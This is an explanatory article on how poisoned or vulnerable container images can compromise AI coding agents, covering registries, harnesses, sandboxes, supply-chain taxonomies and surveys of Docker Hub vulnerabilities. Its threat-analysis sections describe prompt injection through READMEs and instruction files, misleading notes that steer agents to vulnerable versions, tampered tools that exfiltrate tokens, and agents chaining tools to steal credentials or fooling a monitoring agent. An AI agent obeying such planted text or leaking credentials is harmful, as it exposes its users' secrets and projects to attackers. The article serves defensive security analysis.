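# Poisoned and vulnerable container images as a way to compromise AI agents

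## Container images, registries and the agents that run inside them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command-line shell, in a loop until it finishes a task. Many agents write and test software, which requires an environment with operating-system files, a programming language, libraries and test tools. Most people start with a downloaded container image, which is a packaged file system with settings that a computer uses to start an isolated running environment, called a container. They then add packages, tools and instruction files, and most of what ends up in the container is written by people they don't know.

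A poisoned or vulnerable container image can harm both the agent that runs inside it and the agent's user. An image is poisoned if someone has deliberately put harmful code or text in it, and vulnerable if it has accidental flaws, such as an old library listed in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. A scanner that compares an image with the catalogue will find the old library but not a backdoor planted last week, which has no entry there. Planted code or text can take effect as soon as the container starts or the agent reads the text, while an accidental flaw does nothing until an attacker finds a way to reach it.

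### Images, layers and base images

An image packages all the files, binaries, libraries and configuration that a container needs, according to *What is an image?* in the documentation for Docker, a widely used container platform. Nobody can modify an image after it is created, so making a change requires creating a new image or adding a layer on top of the old one.

Each layer of a container image is a set of file changes. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives the example of a Python application in five layers. The first holds basic commands and a package manager, and the second adds Python and its installer, pip. The third copies in a list of the libraries the application needs, the fourth installs them, and the fifth adds the application's source code. A developer building another Python application can reuse the bottom two layers and add only what differs. An image that other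 images build on is called a base image.

Reuse saves time and disk space, but it also passes on whatever the base contains. If the second layer has a flawed library, so does every image built on it. When the base's publisher fixes the flaw in a new base image, images built on the old one keep the flaw until their owners rebuild them.

A short file called the manifest lists the image's configuration and layers by hash, as the security company Quarkslab explains in *Digging into the OCI Image Specification*. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from content.

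### From a name to a running container

A registry stores images and delivers them by name. Docker Hub is a public registry, and Docker downloads images from it unless the user specifies another. An image's name normally ends in a tag, as in `debian:bookworm`. The publisher can later move a tag to a different image. If the user leaves the tag out, Docker uses `latest`.

A digest, by contrast, always identifies the same content. It is a SHA-256 hash, and even a small change to the image produces a different one, as Docker's *Image digests* explains. Two tags can point to the same digest, and one tag can cover several images, one for each type of processor. Publishers on Docker Hub can also lock their tags so that they can't be moved to a different image, as Janetakis describes in *Docker Hub Immutable Tags*.

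A user who "pins" an image requests it by digest and gets exactly the same content every time. Docker warns that a pinned image therefore no longer receives updates, including security fixes. A digest also doesn't show that an image is safe, because a poisoned image has a stable digest too.

Suppose someone types `docker run -i -t ubuntu /bin/bash`. Docker describes what follows:

1. Docker looks for the image on the local machine and pulls it from the registry if it is missing.
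2. Docker creates a new container from the image.
3. Docker adds a writable file system as the container's top layer, so that programs inside can change files.
4. Docker connects the container to a network. By default the container can reach the outside world through the host's connection.
5. Docker starts the container and runs the command, here a shell.

Docker does not require anyone to inspect an image before running it. If a machine already has a copy of the image, Docker uses that copy, so two people who type the same Docker command can end up with different content. If the user doesn't specify a command to run inside the container, it runs the default set by the image's author.

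Linux kernel namespaces isolate a container from its host and from other containers. This protects the host from the container's contents, but it doesn't protect an agent, a project or a password in the container from the other contents.

### Why installing a package can run its code

Most of the software added to a base image comes from package registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). As with an image registry, a user requests a package by name, and the installer fetches it along with the packages it depends on. Installing a package often runs code as well as copying files. PyPA, the group behind pip, says in *Secure installs* that pip by default does not check for remote tampering and "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

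The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four ways a package can run code. When pip installs a package from source, it runs the package's build program with the user's permissions. Importing the package also runs its code. The other two ways don't require an import. A package can install a `.pth` file, in which Python executes certain lines each time it starts, or a module named `sitecustomize` or `usercustomize`, which Python loads at startup. A malicious release of the library litellm used a `.pth` file in March 2026.

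Users can narrow these openings by setting pip to refuse source packages and accept only wheels, which are archives that it unpacks without a build step. They can also set it to require a recorded hash for every file. But a wheel can still contain a `.pth` file, and Python will run the executable lines in such files until version 3.18, which will ignore them.

npm has moved faster on installation. With version 12, which became generally available in July 2026, it no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless someone has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A project records its permissions in a list, which npm provides a command to manage. This is a real change from the older rule that "installing runs code", though a package's ordinary code still runs once a program loads it. An agent with a shell can also type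 the command that grants permission.

### The model, the harness and the environment

A language model produces text and cannot run a command by itself. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent systems and define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model, including the loop, the tools, management of the model's context and the safety controls. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system they studied, has roughly 100 lines of code and one tool, the Bash shell, while Claude Code has 43 tools. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements of a harness, whatever its size: an agent loop, a tool interface, context management and control mechanisms.

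*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) places the harness between the model and the execution environment, where commands run. In one turn of the loop, the model writes a command, such as `pip install -r requirements.txt`. The harness checks the command against its rules and may ask the user for approval. A shell in the environment then executes it. The harness adds the output to the model's context, and the model uses it to write the next command.

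An environment therefore affects an agent both through code that runs beside it and through text that the model reads. Indirect prompt injection occurs when the model treats some of that text as an instruction.

Text in a container can reach the model without the agent running a command to read it, because many harnesses automatically load instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, from the project. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined also support skills, which are downloadable folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task.

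Besides files and a shell, the environment usually includes environment variables, named values that programs can read. Users often supply credentials in these variables. The environment may also have network access, which lets an agent fetch packages. An attacker can use the same access to send out stolen data.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's commands can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what its coding agent Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask first. In the usual local preset, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project directory without asking, but asks before using the network.

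Hosted services differ a good deal in their defaults:

| Service | Network while the agent works | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | Off | Present during setup, removed before the agent starts |
| Claude Code cloud sessions (Anthropic's *Cloud environments*) | Limited to a list that includes package registries, GitHub and Docker Hub | Any command can read an ordinary variable; a proxy can hold network secrets outside the machine |
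| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes for developers' own agents (OpenAI) | On | The agent's code can read ordinary variables; a vault can hold secrets outside the sandbox |

Keeping a key outside the machine stops code inside from copying it but not from using it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, GitHub credentials never enter the machine, and a proxy attaches them to outgoing requests. But the proxy does not restrict which branches a push can update, and Anthropic tells users to set those limits on GitHub.

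### Where agents meet environments that strangers built

Cloud coding services are the most obvious place where container images and AI agents meet. The provider supplies the base image, and the user's setup adds third-party software. In Codex cloud, setup scripts have full internet access even though the agent's own access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. An offline agent can therefore still run alongside a package downloaded minutes earlier. OpenAI also publishes a base image, codex-universal, for testing scripts locally. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environments*, shows the usual command, which uses the movable `latest` tag.

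Development containers, which are equipped for writing software, raise the same question on a programmer's own machine. Development Containers' *Development Container Specification* standardises how to describe them, with settings held in a project file called `devcontainer.json`. Some settings can also sit in a label on the image, and tools merge them in automatically, according to the *Dev Container metadata reference*. Third parties publish add-ons called Features, whose start-up commands run before the user's own. Someone who reads `devcontainer.json` carefully could still miss both the settings in the image label and the commands in the Features.

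Some users turn off the agent's own sandbox and approvals when they run it inside such a container, and rely on the container for protection. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can then steal anything available in the container, including the Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

Tool servers are another route. These programs give an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database, and their publishers can ship them as container images. Researchers also download large collections of images to test and train agents.

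### A private copy and a live service

Agents that "share" an environment may be using the same running container, or separate containers started from the same image. If a hundred containers start from one image, a poisoned file in that image reaches all of them. Each container has its own writable layer, so anything an agent breaks in one doesn't affect the others, and the change disappears when the container is removed unless it was saved to persistent storage.

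Several agents may instead write to the same disk, database or running tool server. A compromised agent can then leave a file or message there that the others pick up, even if every image was clean at the start.

Sessions that start from a saved setup also get private copies of its files. After a first session, Anthropic stores a snapshot of the files that the setup script wrote, and later sessions start from it for up to about seven days. Packages that an agent installs mid-session do not carry over. A bad download during setup can therefore reach every session started from that snapshot for up to about a week, even though the sessions never write to one another's disks. OpenAI's templates for hosted sandboxes save the configuration rather than a running workspace, so each session has its own files.

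### An example: setting up a cloned project

A developer wants to work on an open-source Python project. She starts a container from a public Python image, clones the project into it and puts a source-control token in an environment variable, so that the agent can push its changes. The container has ordinary network access. Then she tells the agent to set up the project and get the tests to pass. From here on, she and the agent trust strangers at several points:

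1. The image's name and tag. She trusts the publisher, anyone who can get into the publisher's account, and the authors of every layer underneath.
2. The image's contents. Its default command may run at the start, and a planted startup file would run each time the agent calls Python.
3. The project's text. The agent opens the README, and the harness may load an instruction file. Any contributor whose changes the project accepted could have written either.
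4. The dependencies. The agent installs the packages that the project lists, and these bring in others that neither the developer nor the project's authors may know by name. Some run build code at once.
5. The output. Error messages and installation notes go back to the model as text, and a package's author can choose the wording.
6. The agent's repairs. If a library is missing, the agent may pick a package, a script or another image by itself. The developer never chose that stranger.
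7. The tests. They import the packages and so execute the packages' code.

Malicious code in the container image, a build step or a test can read the token and send it away without involving the model. An instruction in the README works only if the model follows it. If the container image is merely vulnerable, the attacker must also exploit the flaw. For example, an outdated image-processing library becomes dangerous once the project contains a picture crafted to exploit it. In each case, the attacker can do whatever the token permits, which may include changing the developer's other projects.

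Several kinds of evidence bear on these points of trust. Threat analyses identify possible attacks. Surveys of registries count flaws, leaked secrets and malware in published images, but do not show that any agent ran those images. Incident reports cover actual attacks, many of them against ordinary developers and build systems. Security tests probe the platforms on which agents run. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a bad package or instruction and measure how often the agent installs the package or follows the instruction, while observational studies record what agents fetch without a planted attack. Studies of training and evaluation examine environments that people use in large numbers. The attacks found in all this work also provide a test for the proposed defences: signatures, records of how an image was built, and lists of its components.

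## Threat analysis: what changes when the occupant is an agent

A threat analysis identifies what an attacker could do to a system, and through which parts, before anyone measures how often such attacks happen. Much of this analysis already exists for container images, because developers and build servers have run strangers' images for years. Running an agent in the container changes some of it, but less than some of the literature suggests.

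### The agent's state, and what an image can do to it

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, model a working agent's state S in three parts: the file system F, the environment variables E and the context memory M. The context holds the user's requests, the output of commands and the model's reasoning. At each turn t the agent takes an action a, and the state changes:

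S(t+1) = δ(S(t), a(t)), where S = ⟨F, E, M⟩

The function δ represents the action's effect on the state. If the agent runs a test, for example, δ includes the files the test writes and the output that goes into the context.

The image's author decides most of F's initial contents and sets default environment variables. `PATH` lists the directories that the shell searches for a command, so an author who puts their own directory first decides which program runs when the agent types `git`. `PIP_INDEX_URL` can send pip to a different package registry. The context starts with the harness's prompt and the user's request, which come from outside the image, but text from the image enters it whenever a command prints something or the harness loads an instruction file.

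A poisoned image can also change δ. The effect of `pip install requests` depends on the image's copy of pip. An altered copy could install the right package, print the usual messages and also send a token to the attacker. The context would then contain a record of a normal installation.

Published threat models often assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the agent's tools. In *ToolHazard* (2026), the attacker can write to emails, documents and database records but cannot alter the tools. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) assumes that tool implementations are trustworthy and that retrieved content arrives untampered. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) includes a poisoned environment among the attacker's capabilities but treats the installed system tools as trusted. These are reasonable ways to limit a study, but the tools in a downloaded image were supplied by a stranger, so a defence that works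 under these assumptions may fail there.

### The ways in are mostly old

Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, and arranged 107 attack vectors in a tree. They linked the vectors to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. Ladisa (2023), in *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, gives 117 vectors. At the root is the attacker's goal, which is to get malicious code into an open-source component so that it runs on the machines of people further down the chain. The tree has three main branches:

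| Branch | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New malicious package | Publishes a project and advertises it | Malicious projects on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub |
| Name confusion | Publishes under a name that resembles a trusted one | `dajngo` for `django` |
| Subverted package | Corrupts the source, build or distribution of a legitimate project | A malicious release from a maintainer's stolen account |

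All three work as well against an agent as against a person. Agents add a new source of name confusion, because a language model can invent a plausible package name that an attacker then registers. But the taxonomy covers only how malicious code gets in, not what it does next. Most of the proposed differences between agents and earlier kinds of victims arise at that later stage, or when someone chooses what to install.

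### Text becomes a possible instruction

A model may act on text in a README that a Python interpreter would ignore. David C explains why this is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker puts a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this by having the database engine handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it has, whoever wrote it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

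An attacker can poison an image with a sentence, and a malware scanner will find no code to flag. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a README that tells the AI to download and execute a file. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this kind of attack, in which the agent mistakes text for a command, from manipulation of the agent's judgment, which requires no command. For example, a note in the image could say that the tests fail with any version of a library later than 2.1, when version 2.1 has a known vulnerability. The agent may then install the vulnerable version. It has to read such notes to do its job, and a filter that looks for instructions would not catch this one.

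The best reply is that some models have become hard to fool. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on 1,804 attacks that the testing company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time in coding tasks. A separate safety filter switched about half of the coding runs to an older Claude model, but this made little difference to the rate. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

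Persistent attackers succeed more often. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or in 18 when Anthropic's injection detectors were on. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target setup or get so many tries. An attacker who publishes a container image has an advantage over most, because they know much of the environment, having built it, and can test attacks against the same public model before publishing.

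Instruction files are a harder case than these tests suggest. When a harness loads `CLAUDE.md` from a project, it presents the text as guidance to follow, so a model that rightly distrusts command output may still obey the file.

### The image supplies the evidence

An agent learns about its surroundings almost entirely through tool output. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "trust gap" for evaluators' habit of testing whether agents can use tools correctly but not whether they doubt what the tools return. They also describe a "grounding paradox", in which relying on outside sources makes a model fabricate less but leaves it more exposed to whoever controls those sources. Their experiments used 2024 models on citation tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about current coding agents.

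The argument is stronger for a poisoned image, where the attacker can control the tools as well as the content. An agent that suspects a file may check it with `sha256sum`, but that program also came with the image, so the attacker may have altered it.

A developer who opens a shell in the same container has the same problem, but she can check another machine, ask a colleague or remember that the output looked different last week. Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has no second source of information. That assumption is too strong for many real agents, which can search the web. A harness that runs outside the container can also hash the container's files from there. How much worse off the agent is than the developer therefore depends on whether it has any tool that the image's author could not tamper with.

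### The pause before an installation

A person about to type `pip install` has a chance to notice that the package name looks odd, but an agent that installs dependencies without asking removes that chance. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, count such unprompted installation as a benefit of agents. They argue that having the harness ask the user to approve every command would remove most of the advantage of using an agent, and that most developers would sooner or later choose "allow all". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that agents select dependencies and change build settings with limited human oversight. The attacker may not need to exploit any flaw. *MalTool* (2026) notes that malicious tools run because the agent picks them for its task.

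The pause was a limited check, though, because the developer saw only the few package names she typed. Package managers were already fetching dozens or hundreds of indirect dependencies for a project, which Ladisa and colleagues say are too many to review rigorously in practice. Losing the pause matters for typosquatting, which relies on a mistake in the typed name, but much less for a trusted package that turns malicious in a minor update.

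A machine can also do the checking. Claude Code's default permission mode uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. The agent itself may also notice a suspicious package, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Credentials, and help in finding them

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines security flaws in the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own computers. It describes them as ordinary software faults made more serious by the agent's access to the shell, files and the user's stored credentials. A containerised agent usually has less access, but it still needs some credentials to be useful. If the harness runs inside the container, it also needs a key to call the model. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that this key must stay outside the container, hidden from the program that uses it.

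An agent can also do the attacker's searching. Ordinary credential-stealing code looks in places its author thought of in advance. With a planted instruction, an attacker can simply ask for "the deployment credentials", and the agent can read the configuration, follow references between files and work out which secret matters.

Shah and Kathrotia show how harmless tools can combine in such a theft. One tool checks a configuration file and copies the credentials in it to a temporary report. Another posts the report to a web address. Across this and other kinds of harm, three Gemini Flash models completed such chains in 72.9% to 84.5% of trials. Five scanners that examined the tools one at a time flagged none of them. Some trials began with a routine-looking work order, so the agent was doing what someone had apparently asked. The rates measure how readily agents carry out plausible work with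 bad consequences, and they would probably be lower for instructions that an agent came across in an image.

For most thefts, code is more reliable than an agent because it can search the usual places in milliseconds, whereas an agent might refuse. The agent is useful to the attacker when the secret is somewhere unusual or when the attacker can plant only text.

David C recommends lowering a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion. Applied strictly to a stranger's image, the rule would leave the agent with no credentials, so it could not push its own work. Keeping the credentials in a proxy outside the container is a compromise.

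### Many agents start from one image

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a single malicious entry in a shared skill registry can spread to every deployment that installs skills automatically. Checking hashes doesn't help if the harmful text was there from the start.

Agents that share an image often share a model, so a sentence that misleads one will probably mislead the others. As a hypothetical example, if each of 100 developers independently has a 10% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. If 100 copies of one agent make the same judgment every time, the chance stays at 10%. Real developers are not fully independent and real agents vary from run to run, so the actual chances lie between these figures.

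Correlated failure is an old problem too. According to Ladisa and colleagues, about 18,000 customers downloaded the infected version of SolarWinds' Orion, a network-management platform. Using the same image everywhere also helps the defender, who has one digest to search for in the logs and one image to replace.

### What one run leaves for the next

Joos and Pradel list an earlier agent run among the ways a malicious script can enter an environment. Shah and Kathrotia describe a delayed version, in which an agent changes a test file or build setting during one session and the harm occurs later, when an automated test uses it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that what a session leaves behind can also be text. An entry in an agent's long-term memory may break no rule when it is written and still change the agent's decisions in a later session,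 or reach another agent through a message.

Build systems had a version of this problem before agents did. The taxonomy of Ladisa and colleagues includes build jobs that tamper with resources shared between projects. With agents, a note in a shared folder, which would not affect a compiler, can also redirect the next run.

The usual defense is to discard the sandbox after each run, but this doesn't remove anything the run pushed to a repository or wrote to a shared cache. It also doesn't fix a compromise that comes from the image itself, because the next sandbox starts from the same image.

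### The case that little has changed

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the main danger is ordinary malware. A planted startup file runs whether a person, a build server or an agent starts Python. Build servers have long run strangers' code unattended, often with credentials for publishing software. The remedies are also familiar. Ladisa and colleagues listed sandboxing and version pinning as safeguards in 2022, and the 17 experts they surveyed rated pinning among the most useful safeguards for their cost.

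Tests by Joos and Pradel partly support the sceptic. The tests combined 85 harmful goals with four attack routes to make 340 attacks, and 99.41% succeeded against an agent without supervision. In three of the four routes, the harmful action was in a tool, script or test that the agent ran. For instance, one tool checked a code change as described but also deleted a system password file. Nothing in the tool's description or output revealed the deletion, so even a very suspicious reader of the transcript would have missed it.

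The same work also suggests, more hopefully, that a model can check more of an agent's actions than a person would have the patience to. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or contact a server. Fixed rules settle the common ones, and a second model judges whether the others are safe and necessary for the task. This cut the attack success rate to 10.59%, while the agent completed about as many of its tasks as before. It added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task, which is less than a developer would charge to review the calls.

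The fixed rules, however, allow trusted system programs to start without review, and in a poisoned image those programs may themselves be malicious, although their later requests could still be reviewed. Vyskočil and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can trick one agent may be able to trick the agent watching it.

Planted code is largely the same threat to an agent as to a build server. It works without any help from the model, and most of the defences against it are ones that build servers already needed. Agents add more risk when the image contains planted text, which was harmless to build servers, or when they choose software themselves, since a build server normally installs what someone has already listed.

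### An illustration: a tag that is malicious for 83 minutes

Suppose an attacker moves a popular image's tag to a malicious image, and the publisher restores it 83 minutes later. The 83-minute window comes from a real incident in April 2026, when an attacker used stolen publisher credentials to overwrite five tags of the image for KICS, a security scanner (Docker, *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks*, 2026).

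Assume that everyone requests the image by its movable tag and that no machine uses a cached copy. A developer who pulls the image once that day, at a random time, has this chance of getting the malicious version:

83 / 1,440 minutes ≈ 5.8%

A company that starts 200 fresh sandboxes an hour, day and night, will start this many from the malicious image:

200 × 83 / 60 ≈ 277

The developer will probably avoid exposure, but the company certainly won't. The risk per download is the same for both, since 277 of the company's 4,800 daily sandboxes is also 5.8%. The difference comes from volume, so a build service that pulled the image as often would be just as exposed. It matters for agents to the extent that people run them in large numbers.

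Caching makes an incident less likely but larger. Suppose the company instead downloads the image once a day, at a random time, and starts all its sandboxes from that copy. It now has a 94.2% chance of avoiding the attack and a 5.8% chance of starting 4,800 poisoned sandboxes before the next download. The average is still 277 poisoned sandboxes.

If the developer and the company both pin a digest recorded before the attack, neither is exposed to the malicious image in any version of the example. But anyone who pinned a digest recorded during the 83 minutes would keep getting the malicious image even after the publisher restored the tag.

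### Predictions that evidence can test

Each of the proposed differences implies something that researchers can check:

- If text is a serious route, planted instructions without any malicious code should change what current agents do, at rates that vary with the model and the harness. Rates near zero even for attackers who adapt would leave ordinary malware as the main concern.
- If the lost pause matters, agents should install suspicious packages more often than developers do on the same task. The patient-inspector argument predicts the reverse, at least for agents whose instructions tell them to check.
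- If agents are useful to attackers, real incidents should include malware that looks for agents, gives them instructions or steals their keys. Attacks that look the same as those on build servers would favour the sceptic.
- If failures are correlated, a small number of base images and packages should account for much of what agents run, and one bad release should appear in many environments within hours.
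- If leftover state matters, tests of agent platforms should find files, credentials or messages that pass from one session to another through shared storage, even where the containers themselves are well isolated.
- Pinning and signature checks should stop an attacker who swaps an image after its publisher has approved it. They should do nothing about a harmful sentence that was already in the image when the publisher signed it.

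## Surveys of public container images

Researchers have scanned public container images since at least 2015, mostly on Docker Hub. Their surveys show what a downloaded image is likely to contain, whether a person, a build server or an agent uses it. In August 2026, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz used their system, ChimangoScan, to scan 52,895 images with six tools, far more images than anyone had used before to compare scanners (*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*).

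### Finding and ranking the images

Docker Hub offers no complete list of its contents, and its search returns at most 10,000 results. Kapelinski and colleagues therefore searched for names by their first character and added another character whenever a search hit the limit, going from `py` to `pya`, `pyb` and so on. They found 12,716,568 repositories in about two million searches. A repository is a named collection of versions of an image, and Docker Hub publishes one count of pulls, or downloads, per repository.

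Pull counts totaled 663.8 billion over the registry's history, and 113 repositories accounted for 60.6% of them. The median repository had 62 pulls.

The researchers then worked out which images build on which. They fetched the ordered list of layers in each recent image from the 5.6 million most-pulled repositories and linked every layer to the one above it. They calculated each layer's identifier from its own content and its parent's identifier, so identical layers with different histories stay separate. The resulting trees have 54.4 million links.

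Scanning everything would have taken too long, so they ranked images by an "exposure" score:

E(I) = p(I) + Σ p(D), summed over every downstream image D that I owns

Here p is the pull count of the repository that publishes the image, and a downstream image is one built on I's layers. The owner of an image is whichever has the most pulls among the image itself and those beneath it. This rule ensures that each pull counts only once. For alpine, a small Linux system that many publishers use as a base, the sum is:

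E(alpine) ≈ 11.8 billion + 71 billion ≈ 83 billion

Alpine's score equals an eighth of all recorded pulls, and about 86% of that score comes from images built on alpine. The 52,895 highest-scoring images cover 84.7% of all pulls.

The score works well for ordering a scanning queue, but the ownership rule can make it understate the reach of a flaw in an obscure base image. Suppose image A has 100 pulls, image B, built on A, has 300, and image C, built on B, has 5. B owns C, so E(B) is 305 and E(A) is only 100, although a flaw in A could reach all three images and their 405 pulls.

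Pull counts are also a rough measure of how many users are at risk today. Alpine's 83 billion pulls include downloads made years before its current flaws existed. One build server may pull an image thousands of times, while a company that keeps a local copy pulls it once.

### Nearly every image has a known vulnerability

Of the scanned images, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability, and 93.4% had one rated critical, the highest level of severity. The most common vulnerable packages were basic ones, including the compression library zlib, which had a known flaw in 84.3% of images, and the encryption library OpenSSL, which had one in 74.1%.

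Popular images were no safer. The rank correlation between an image's pulls and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship, and the correlation between pulls and the exposure score was −0.02. *Vulnerability Analysis of 2500 Docker Hub Images* (Wist, Helsem and Gligoroski, 2020) had also found no correlation between pulls and vulnerabilities. An agent or developer who picks the most-downloaded image for safety therefore gains little protection against known flaws.

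Recent updates are a better sign of fewer vulnerabilities. Images updated within a year had a median of 414 vulnerability findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones. But updating can't remove vulnerabilities that have no fix. In *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs*, Zerouali and colleagues (2018) found that nearly half of the vulnerabilities in the Debian-based containers they studied had no fix.

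The layer trees show how far a single flaw can spread. Kapelinski and colleagues found one zlib flaw, CVE-2026-27171, directly in 23,013 of the scanned images that they could place in the trees. Another 1,129,391 images build on those, about 49 for each affected image. The researchers call this a lower bound because the trees cover only 44% of repositories. But the count does not exclude images that may install a fixed zlib in a later layer.

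Haque and Babar (2021), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, built a sample bulletin-board application from Docker's documentation and scanned it. The scanner listed 69 vulnerabilities, 65 of them inherited from the base image. A review of only the packages added to that base would therefore have covered the source of just four.

The survey results vary too much to be read as a trend. According to Wist and colleagues, the share of official images, which Docker maintains, with a high-rated vulnerability was 36% in 2015, 80% in 2017 and 46% in 2020. In 2026 it was 93.8%. Each survey used different scanners and samples. The catalogue of known vulnerabilities has also grown, and 68.4% of the distinct CVEs found in 2026 have identifiers from 2020 or later. An image unchanged since 2019 can therefore look much worse today than it did then.

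### The scanners disagree

A scanner lists the packages in an image and then looks them up in databases of known vulnerabilities (*ORCA*, 2025). Scanners can differ at either step. Kapelinski and colleagues ran three vulnerability scanners, Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner, which use different databases. They also ran one tool to list components, one to check for unsafe settings and one to look for secrets.

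The three vulnerability scanners produced 80.7 million distinct findings, each a single flaw in one package in one image. Only 2.7% of the findings were reported by all three scanners, 66.8% were reported by just one, and the best scanner missed about a third.

Trivy's failures explain a small part of this gap. It failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because copies running at the same time competed for one cache, so three-way agreement on those images was impossible. If the failed images had average numbers of findings and those findings would have matched as often as the rest, the shared portion would rise only to about 3.4%. Scanners may also use different names for the same flaw or package, which would count as disagreement here.

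Scanners agreed more in smaller tests. *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (Kaur et al., 2020) compared scanners on 44 images. Overlap between pairs of scanners ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, where 1 means identical lists.

Despite the disagreement between scanners, the claim that nearly every image has some listed flaw is fairly safe, because the median image had 885 findings across all the tools and would still have some flaws if most of those findings were wrong. Comparing counts, such as 300 vulnerabilities in one image and 200 in another, means little unless the same scanner examined both. Agreement between scanners doesn't prove that a finding is correct, and a finding from only one scanner may be a false alarm or a real flaw that the other two missed.

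### A listed flaw may be impossible to use

Scanners mostly match version numbers, so they can't tell whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *SCARVA*, set two conditions for a flaw in a library to affect the application that uses it:

1. Input that an attacker controls can travel from the application to the vulnerable code.
2. The program can get into a state that triggers the flaw.

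Version 1.4.7 of the web server nginx meets both conditions when it uses OpenSSL 1.0.1f, which contains the Heartbleed flaw. Anyone who can connect to the server's encrypted pages can send it a malformed request. MongoDB 8.2.6, a database, includes an old version of the Brotli compression library with a known flaw, but by default it doesn't use Brotli for network messages, so an attacker's data never reaches the faulty code.

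Other listed flaws are in software that never runs in the container. Zerouali and colleagues found 433 vulnerabilities in the `linux` source package, more than in any other, and more than half of the containers used that package. But containers run on their host's kernel. An image usually has only header files from this package, for compiling programs, so most of those 433 flaws can't be exploited through the image's copy.

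Estimates of how many alerts are false depend heavily on how "false" is defined. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 92.0% in a sample of alerts from open-source projects, largely because the programs never called the vulnerable functions. In *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories*, Marin, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a rate of about 10% for 30 components made for serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs small functions on demand. They counted an alert as false only if the source code never mentioned the package. If a program imports a library but never calls its vulnerable function, the alert would count as false in the first study and true in the second. The first study's stricter test is better for judging real danger, though neither test establishes that an attack would work.

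A high severity rating doesn't necessarily mean that a vulnerability is easy to exploit. Haque and Babar give the example of CVE-2019-14899, which is rated high even though an attacker needs administrator access, a position on the local network and some action by the user.

### What an agent's work can reach

Most research on reachability assumes that a container has one job. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) describes 15 machine-learning containers from which researchers removed every file that a given task did not use. This eliminated between 66% and 99% of the known vulnerabilities, and the three containers whose performance they checked worked as well as before. But the set of unneeded files changes with the task, so the method suits a container that only trains a model or only serves one.

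A coding agent has no such fixed job, so its owner can't say in advance which programs it will run. When Kaur and colleagues stripped down five scientific images in a similar way, they typically removed compilers, unused Python packages and compression tools. An agent may need any of these, for example to compile a library or unpack a user's archive.

Curl, a program for downloading files, had a known vulnerability in 53.9% of the images that Kapelinski and colleagues scanned. In a container that only runs a database, curl may go unused for years. But an agent working in an image with a vulnerable version of curl might read a project's README that tells it to fetch test data from an address an attacker controls. If the agent runs curl, the attacker controls the reply, which meets the first of the two conditions. The second depends on details such as which protocol and options the agent uses,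 and many curl flaws would remain out of reach.

Agents can also change the second condition. The MongoDB example is safe because of a setting, which an agent can edit. An agent trying to make a service faster might turn on a feature that the image's publisher had left off, and so start running the old library that the feature uses.

If an exploit succeeds, the attacker gets the permissions of the program the agent was running. In 79.1% of the scanned images, the publisher had not set up a separate user account, so programs run by default as root, the administrator inside the container.

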